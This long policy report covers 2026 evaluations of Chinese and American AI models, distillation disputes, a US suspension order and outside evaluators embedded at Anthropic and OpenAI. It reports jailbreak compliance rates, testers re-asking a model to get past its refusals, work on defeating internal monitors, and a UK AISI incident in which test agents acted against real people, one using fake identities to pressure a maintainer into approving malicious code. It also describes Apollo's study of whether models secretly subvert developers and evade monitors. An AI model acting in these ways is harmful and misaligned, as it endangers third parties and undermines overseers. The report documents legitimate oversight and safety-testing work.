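CAISI first evaluated Chinese models in September 2025, when it ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement from the centre's parent agency, reported the largest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's best. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek was also more expensive than an American model that Axios' *AI standards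 institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini, which cost 35 percent less for similar results.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented these findings as a victory, calling the exercise an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying that it showed American dominance. His department promotes American industry, so readers abroad had reason to wonder whether it would have published the opposite result. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that the tests left out V3.2, which DeepSeek had just released. Such omissions are hard to avoid when testing takes weeks, but this one meant that the claim of dominance rested on older DeepSeek models.

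CAISI's later work makes it harder to accuse it of simple bias. It chose its benchmarks for V4 before it saw any results. It found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that no publicly available attack tricked GLM-5.2 into carrying out an attacker's instructions hidden in an email or document.

Between these evaluations, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. It was the most capable Chinese model at that point, but CAISI judged it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 93 percent to GPT-5's 92 on one mathematics contest, but 40 percent to GPT-5's 74 on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

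V4's results were similarly uneven. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about two months earlier. The table shows CAISI's results for six of its nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics contest) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
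| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

A developer can train its models, deliberately or not, on public test questions, which may explain why V4 did relatively badly on the two private benchmarks. But V4 also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public. Difficulty probably explains some of the pattern, because a test can't show which model is better when every model scores above 90 percent.

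Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, fell between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI placed its overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and its cyber ability near that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent.

CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, before Moonshot had released the weights. They could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which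 the leading American models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on this benchmark alone, so they gave it a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

### How many months behind?

UK AISI published its own estimate of the gap in July 2026, using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, which ranged from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for experts with more than ten years' experience. It also tested both models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours.

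On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4 matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its unpublished 2025 tests. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

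UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns readers not to infer anything about other capabilities from its results. V4 shows why, since UK AISI found it five months behind on short cyber tasks, while CAISI, which also tested science, mathematics and reasoning, found it eight months behind overall. UK AISI also declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in cyber ability it saw in April from two closed American models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

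Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models in the world by an average of four months in general ability between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the latest date when the world's best model was not significantly better. Under this test, an open-weight model can count as having caught up while its score is still slightly lower. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

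This gap is between open and closed models, so it describes China only because the best open-weight models are Chinese. A Chinese company could keep a better model closed. But in Epoch's spring data, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which was sold only through an API, scored 149, below the 152 of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6.

| Tester | Model | Abilities tested | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
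| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, short tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, short tasks | 5 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model each day | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |

The two governments agree on GLM-5.2's cyber ability, which is encouraging, but both use the same testing software, Inspect, so their results may share some of its faults.

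Epoch thinks its figure may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also finds that private tests can overstate the gap. Testers often rent access to Chinese models from outside hosts to keep their questions away from the developer, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoids this problem when it hosts the weights itself.

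By the autumn, published estimates of the gap seemed to differ widely. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence note that put the best Chinese models just 3 percent behind, based on LiveBench scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Later that month, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber ability. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the general gap could reach nine months. The 3 percent figure does not contradict the others, because a percentage difference in scores can't be converted into months without knowing how quickly scores on that test rise. But it is less useful to an official who wants to know how long she has to prepare.

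Better evaluation data may not change many minds in Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that for a year evaluations have consistently found Chinese models behind, yet people still describe China as catching up or winning. Qian blames an anxiety that leads people to notice only the evidence that confirms it.

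### Why a test gives a minimum

A test shows the least a model can do, and someone else might get more from it with more effort. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics until CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai that tells the model how to lay out its answer. UK AISI did not look for such improvements and says that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. Both institutes also left the models' trained-in refusals in place, although anyone who has the weights can remove them. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of UK AISI's cyber tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and the testers got round this by asking again.

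Foreign testers are at a further disadvantage with closed models. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, because safeguards that block a request also lower the score. It could do this because American developers cooperate with it. A foreign government that bought access to the public versions would get lower scores than CAISI did.

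The developer may also have a stronger model that it has not released to the public. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, which include Mythos Preview as a comparison, it scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, while Opus 4.8, which anyone in a permitted country could buy, scored 38. A foreign government that tested Opus 4.8, however thoroughly, would have learned nothing about the stronger model. Epoch notes a similar limit in its own index, which includes only models with enough public results and so misses some that companies hold back. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, the true gap between the two countries' models is wider than the measured one.

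Even a perfect test of a released model measures work the developer has already finished, and testing adds to the delay. CAISI published its results on Kimi K2 Thinking five weeks after the model came out, and the company may have trained a successor in that time.

If a model has seen the test questions in training, its score may exceed its real ability. A public benchmark score therefore does not guarantee a minimum level of ability, which is a strong reason for government testers to write their own questions and keep them secret.

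### Distillation

Somebody who questions a model to measure it can also keep the answers and use them for distillation. The copier sends a large number of varied prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and saves each prompt x with its answer y. It then trains its own model, the student, to make the teacher's answers more likely, by reducing the quantity

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The copier never needs the teacher's weights. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are worth more, since they let the student learn the steps as well as the result.

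Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone distil it. But Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

Both companies accused Chinese developers of doing this in February 2026. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models, and had hidden where their requests came from by sending them through other companies' services. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. It also said that DeepSeek had prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers,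 and that MiniMax had switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release.

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency took up the accusation, saying that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models in "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation activities", as reported in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

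Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train its base model might have contained text generated by those models. This reply does not address the Claude accounts.

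Outsiders can't verify the accusations, because only Anthropic and OpenAI hold the account records. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. But Anthropic's figures are specific, and a company has little reason to disclose that strangers opened thousands of false accounts with it.

The records also don't show how much the copying helped. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains the model's weakness at the hardest exploits. This is plausible because the public versions of American models block much of that work, so a copier would get few examples to learn from.

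### How to tell a tester from a copier

The largest campaigns are recognizable by volume alone. Two of CAISI's benchmarks, on hacking and software repair, contain 774 tasks in total. If a model exchanges 100 messages with the testing software on each task, one full run produces 77,400 exchanges. MiniMax's alleged total equals about 168 such runs, far more than anyone needs to grade a model. DeepSeek's equals about two, so volume alone could not distinguish it from an ordinary evaluation.

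The content of the prompts is better evidence of whether someone is testing a model or copying it. Testers ask every model the same questions and already have a way to grade the answers. A copier wants as much variety as possible and has no use for questions it can already answer.

Using false accounts looks suspicious, even though an honest tester might do it to keep the developer from giving it special treatment. A government that tests under its own name avoids the suspicion but runs that risk.

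The terms of service also don't cleanly separate testing a model from copying it. British officials who buy access to Claude and grade its answers break no rule against building competitors. Chinese officials doing the same would probably have to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions first, even though they copied nothing. In disputes over automated collection from public websites, courts have faced the separate question of whether breaking such terms is also unlawful.

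The decisive difference is how the buyer uses the model's answers, which only the buyer knows. A government can make its good faith easier to believe by publishing its methods and keeping the answers from its own country's developers. A government that also funds those developers would find it hard to show that it had kept the answers from them.

Developers no longer rely on buyers' promises. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and that American developers now obscure their models' reasoning, reportedly causing problems for DeepSeek. These measures also affect any foreign government that tests the models as a customer. It can still grade the final answers, but it can no longer read the reasoning behind them, and the developer may close its account if it asks a long series of unusual questions.

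## Government testers and officials inside AI companies

A government that tests a model as a customer sees only what the developer sells, but a developer can agree to show it more. By December 2026, the largest American developers were letting American and British officials test some models before release, often with the safeguards turned off. These officials mostly work from their own offices and can examine the model but not the company. There is no public record of any government outside China stationing its own officials inside a frontier developer on a continuing basis. In China, an official joined the board of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021.

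In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, including one from Meta and one from OpenAI, as part-time lieutenant colonels. This is the nearest American case, but the executives' job was to advise the Army, not to report on their employers.

### What American developers give Washington

In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It later renegotiated both agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to the government technology publication MeriTalk. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five companies as all the major American developers, but that leaves out Meta.

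The fullest official account of this testing is a short press release, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems, which some questions require. In 2024, for example, the agency that looks after the US nuclear arsenal tested an Anthropic model in a top-secret setting to see whether it would reveal weapons knowledge.

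NIST says the agreements are also meant to provide a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition." CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models rely on the unfiltered versions that developers supply.

The press release does not specify how long the agreements last, how long before release a developer must hand over a model, or what CAISI must keep confidential. Nor does it mention weights, training data or records of how a developer uses its internal models. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a section on the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements from its website without explanation. General law gives developers some protection. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without authorisation, and the Freedom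 of Information Act exempts confidential business information from release. These laws mainly prevent leaks to outsiders and leave officials fairly free to share findings within the government.

All of this is voluntary, and no statute defines CAISI's role. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to offer early access for security tests, but according to the Greek outlet Reporter, a White House official told CNBC that companies still decide on releases themselves. The White House finished a testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Foreign governments therefore cannot read the terms on which the US government gets access to American models.

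Access has not given CAISI much influence. In June 2026 it seems to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before its parent, the Commerce Department, blocked it. CAISI's evaluations appear to have had little effect on the decision, which Transformer attributes to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In November the Associated Press, relying on two anonymous former officials, reported that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried in La Nación). Some critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others expect the move to bring the centre more attention and money.

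### British testers and American models

UK AISI is the clearest example of a foreign government getting inside access with developers' consent. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should help to test models before release, but they were slow to follow through. Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything like early access, and a Meta executive complained about having to satisfy testers in every country.

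In the same month, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. They published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December, according to UK AISI's list of publications.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that as a "trusted testing partner" the institute can switch off developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. In July 2026 it was using this access, which no customer has, to run Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters and with open internet access. Other work shows British officials something of how a developer controls its AI in-house. In July the institute also described attempts to defeat the internal monitors that AI companies use, and in November 2025 it reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

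The institute publishes part of what it learns. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview had improved on short hacking challenges and, more significantly, on multi-step simulated attacks. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

UK AISI published the Astra results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. British officials had presumably seen at least some of them earlier, while other governments had to wait.

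American developers have several reasons to agree to this. UK AISI finds faults before criminals do, and does not charge for it. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its June models, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but it also has less than a third of UK AISI's staff. UK AISI has no regulatory powers, so a bad result does not lead directly to a ban. Britain also has no independent company competing at the frontier, which makes it easier to trust with commercially sensitive answers than a government that funds a rival.

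Developers also take a risk when they hand over an unfiltered model, because they depend on the tester's security. In late July 2026, UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. It had run one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs the AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. It partly blamed its own test design, because nobody was monitoring the runs live. The institute disclosed the incident itself and has since tightened its controls, but a developer could reasonably cite the episode as a reason to give foreign testers less access.

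### Europe asks for Mythos

The European Union had much more trouble getting access. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 to about 50 organisations, most of them American. In May, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that European governments and banks could not test their defences against the model. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model that spring, but Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists.

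Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported on 28 May that Commission officials had then arranged to visit Anthropic in San Francisco. Within days, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for early users. But on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

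The US government was also an obstacle. Anthropic maintained that it needed Washington's clearance before giving a foreign government access, and Washington had already blocked some of its earlier attempts to widen the programme, Quartz (2026) reported, citing CNBC and Bloomberg. In the spring, the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations, mainly because of security concerns. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* reports that some officials also feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing down the US government's own work. Foreign testers may therefore lose access simply because they share computing capacity with the developer's home government.

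The best-documented refusal of 2026 was to the EU, though it was closer to a long delay than an outright refusal. According to The Next Web (2026), ENISA would have been the first recipient of the model outside the United States and Britain. That can be true only of public bodies, since at least one South Korean company had already received it.

### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which is the same model with extra safeguards for the general public. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June it received a letter from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*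 (2026) cites an American official confirming that the letter came from the Commerce Department.

The order made no exception for allies, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic had no easy way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, and people involved gave reporters several explanations. Amazon had told the White House that it could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic considered the flaw narrow. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cited a person who said officials also suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos.

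The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust* traces the dispute back several weeks, to officials' anger over Anthropic's choice of foreign users. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access, then learned that about 50 more already had it, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of having ties to China. A White House official said Anthropic took days to name the new recipients, while a person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the South Korean company's name. The sources are anonymous and each side had a reason to blame the other, so outsiders cannot tell which complaint was decisive.

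About two weeks later, the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms again, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Wider access returned only after weeks of negotiation.

There seems to be no public account of what happened to UK AISI in the meantime. As written, the order covered the institute's British staff. They could still use Anthropic's older models, and by 25 July they were running Mythos 5, so any interruption lasted at most about six weeks. During that time, however, a well-connected ally had no right to test the model, regardless of what it had agreed with Anthropic.

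Under long-standing US export regulations, a company that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, even in conversation, makes a "deemed export" to that person's country. If a British official read controlled code on a screen in San Francisco, the developer would have exported it to Britain. The rule matters only if exporting the technology to the person's country requires a licence, and it treats US permanent residents like citizens.

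This rule would rarely affect a British observer in normal times, because the United States dropped most of its licence requirements for Britain and Australia in April 2024. The June order was much broader. It covered allies, and because it referred to any foreign national, it had no obvious exception for permanent residents. It also covered people who only used the models, although a chatbot's users do not normally see its code or learn how it works. No standing rule on model weights applied, because the Trump administration had abandoned one in May 2025, before companies had to comply. But the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, and the order resembles a use of that power.

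In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig later advised developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would make a future ban easier to impose. The June order also hurt American customers, which gave Washington a reason to lift it. A developer that can identify foreign users could cut off only those users, and far fewer Americans would complain.

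### The Chinese state inside Chinese companies

Chinese officials have several ways into a private company, including its Communist Party branch. The party's constitution calls for a branch in any workplace with at least three party members, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for its activities. The members are ordinary employees, and the branch secretary is often a senior manager. Through the branch, the party can put questions to employees who owe it loyalty. They do not necessarily report on unreleased models, and might not understand the test results if they did.

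The state has also bought small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In April 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund set up by the internet regulator, took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The stake let it appoint one of three directors, and it chose Wu Shugang, an official with a background in propaganda and internet regulation. A state-backed fund took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Both groups now develop leading AI models. A director can ordinarily see budgets and strategy, which would include several facts that foreign analysts try to infer from satellite images. But the government bought these stakes mainly to control what appears on news and video platforms, and it is unclear how much these boards are told about model research.

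Officials sometimes work on a company's premises. In 2015 China's Ministry of Public Security announced that it would set up police offices inside major internet companies. In 2019 the city of Hangzhou assigned officials to 100 local companies, including Alibaba, and said the officials would solve problems for the firms and not interfere in their business. China's internet regulator also tests AI models before approving them for public use. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that the regulator's testers had worked from a conference room at one developer. They were mostly checking whether the model gave politically acceptable answers, which doesn't require knowing how the developer trained it.

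Beijing can also ask developers about their internal models, and they would find it hard to refuse because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. The government's main limitation is probably knowing what to ask. Foreign governments get none of these answers and cannot confirm how often Beijing asks.

### Should the observers be officials?

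Americans who want outsiders to have a standing presence inside US AI companies disagree about whether they should be government officials or independent evaluators. So far the White House has chosen neither. The voluntary accord it signed with six technology companies in September relies on internal checks, an outside audit firm and each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

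*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a standing federal team for each of a handful of large developers, modelled on the supervisors whom the Federal Reserve assigns to the biggest banks. These officials would test the developer's models and examine its conduct. ARI wants both because each can reveal problems that the other misses. A test may show that a model has crossed a danger threshold while the developer did nothing about it, and an examination may show that the developer never ran the test.

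ARI argues that there is no healthy market for private evaluators yet. It would let accredited evaluators share the work once enough good ones exist. Officials would still do some of the examinations so that the government could check the private evaluators' work, and only the government could penalise a company.

The policy writer Anton Leicht also wants continuous access, but thinks outside organisations should have it. In his plan, a few people from a body such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would join a developer's internal chat, read its logs, ask executives for meetings and stay in direct contact with the government. One of his reasons is that he thinks the US government lacks people with the expertise to do the job. Another is that several departments are fighting over AI policy. A team built inside one of them could become useless if another won, while outsiders could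 work for whichever department won.

Leicht's third reason is that company safety staff already know the outside evaluators but would fall silent if officials from an intelligence agency joined the conversation. This is plausible, because much of what observers could learn beyond test results comes from unguarded remarks, but it is untested, as no American developer has had such officials in its offices. Finally, he considers permanent access too intrusive for the state itself to have. He compares it to the Chinese Communist Party's practice, which he says extends across most of the industry, and wants a layer of separation between political leaders and the people who see inside these companies.

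Events in 2026 support his worry about politics. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, a company the administration was in dispute with. An official observer at a company would face the same pressures, and the administration could use what the observer saw against a developer it disliked. ARI's answer is to limit the government's power by law. Under its plan, an emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

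Leicht's plan has no such limit, because he doubts that Congress will act in time. He would have White House officials call a company and tell it to let the evaluators in. He admits that this gives the executive a lot of discretion and calls it objectionable, but better than leaving the companies unmonitored. Using outside evaluators would keep officials out of a developer's building, but it would not stop the president from using what the evaluators find.

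Outside evaluators can also become too friendly with the companies they watch. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) notes that METR receives computing credits from developers whose models it tests. She also objects to vetting by intelligence agencies and by industry, and proposes a network of university and nonprofit laboratories with their own computers and funding. Leicht replies that evaluators could be tougher if the government required companies to admit them. He would also rotate staff, but concedes that the risk would remain and that the government would have to oversee the evaluators.

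That concession brings him close to ARI, because a government that oversees evaluators needs experts of its own. They still disagree about the order: ARI would start with officials and add outsiders when the market is ready, while Leicht would start with outsiders because the officials are not ready. American evidence favors Leicht for now, since CAISI has a tiny budget and no permanent head. But UK AISI shows that a government can hire testers whom developers respect if it pays for them and doesn't interfere with their work, though it doesn't show that engineers would speak freely with those testers if they worked alongside them.

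The choice between an American official and an outside evaluator affects how much a foreign government is likely to learn. An American official would report to Washington, probably in a classified document. An outside evaluator could in principle give the same summary to several governments if its contract with the developer allowed that, but it would still be subject to American export controls. The June order applied to foreign nationals regardless of their employer, so it would have barred a British evaluator at an independent body as well as a British official.

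## Independent evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and what was redacted

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work inside their companies, with access to internal records, staff and some unreleased models. These embedded evaluators come from nonprofits and private firms, and no government sent them. Foreign governments benefit because the evaluators publish some of what they find.

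### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He also committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment for his company that day.

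On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant clause as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". That wording is much looser than what Amodei and Altman had promised, and a company could comply with it by hiring an audit firm that reads documents for a few weeks and never speaks to an engineer. The Accord is also voluntary, so a company that ignored the clause would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

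The pledges did not settle who would control the results. Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The hardest disputes were over information that both competitors and evaluators would want.

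### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six researchers from METR received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues who work on the risks of misaligned AI.

METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. CNA describes the same three categories as off limits to the METR team. Both accounts may be right, since an engineer could mention something that the evaluators are not allowed to look up.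 METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Most evaluators will get less than this. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than SecureBio and can publish without permission, though Anthropic may redact their reports too.

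Anthropic says it cannot publish all its safety information, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it wants evaluators to see the information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. METR's first big report gave many conclusions but much less of the evidence.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR and Apollo Research test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, while Goodfire and Transluce specialise in examining how models work internally. OpenAI gives each of them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what the evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from partway through training.

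Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them at length. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether its models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice. The team will test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subversion.
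- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion. It cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unflattering.

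Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs, or if OpenAI confirmed it in writing. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had refused an attestation and how the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions.

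This rule is reasonable because employees can be wrong about parts of the company they don't work in. But it also gives OpenAI some control over the unguarded remarks that make a permanent presence worthwhile. An engineer may speak less freely if her employer must later confirm what she said, especially at a company that has dismissed researchers over alleged leaks. On 14 October METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff.

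At OpenAI, METR will instead look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns by trial and error and receives rewards for success. METR can choose what to look for, draw its own samples from the checkpoints, and read OpenAI's records of suspicious behaviour. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them.

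The table compares four arrangements. It begins with METR's study of how AI speeds up research at Anthropic, which predates the October terms.

| Arrangement | Duration | Access | Right to publish | What the company may remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October | Internal data that Anthropic agreed to supply, and about 15 interviews | METR decides its own conclusions | Any non-public information |
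| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | From October | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No approval needed | Information in narrowly defined categories |
| SecureBio's review at Anthropic | One review | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve | Anything, since Anthropic must approve publication |
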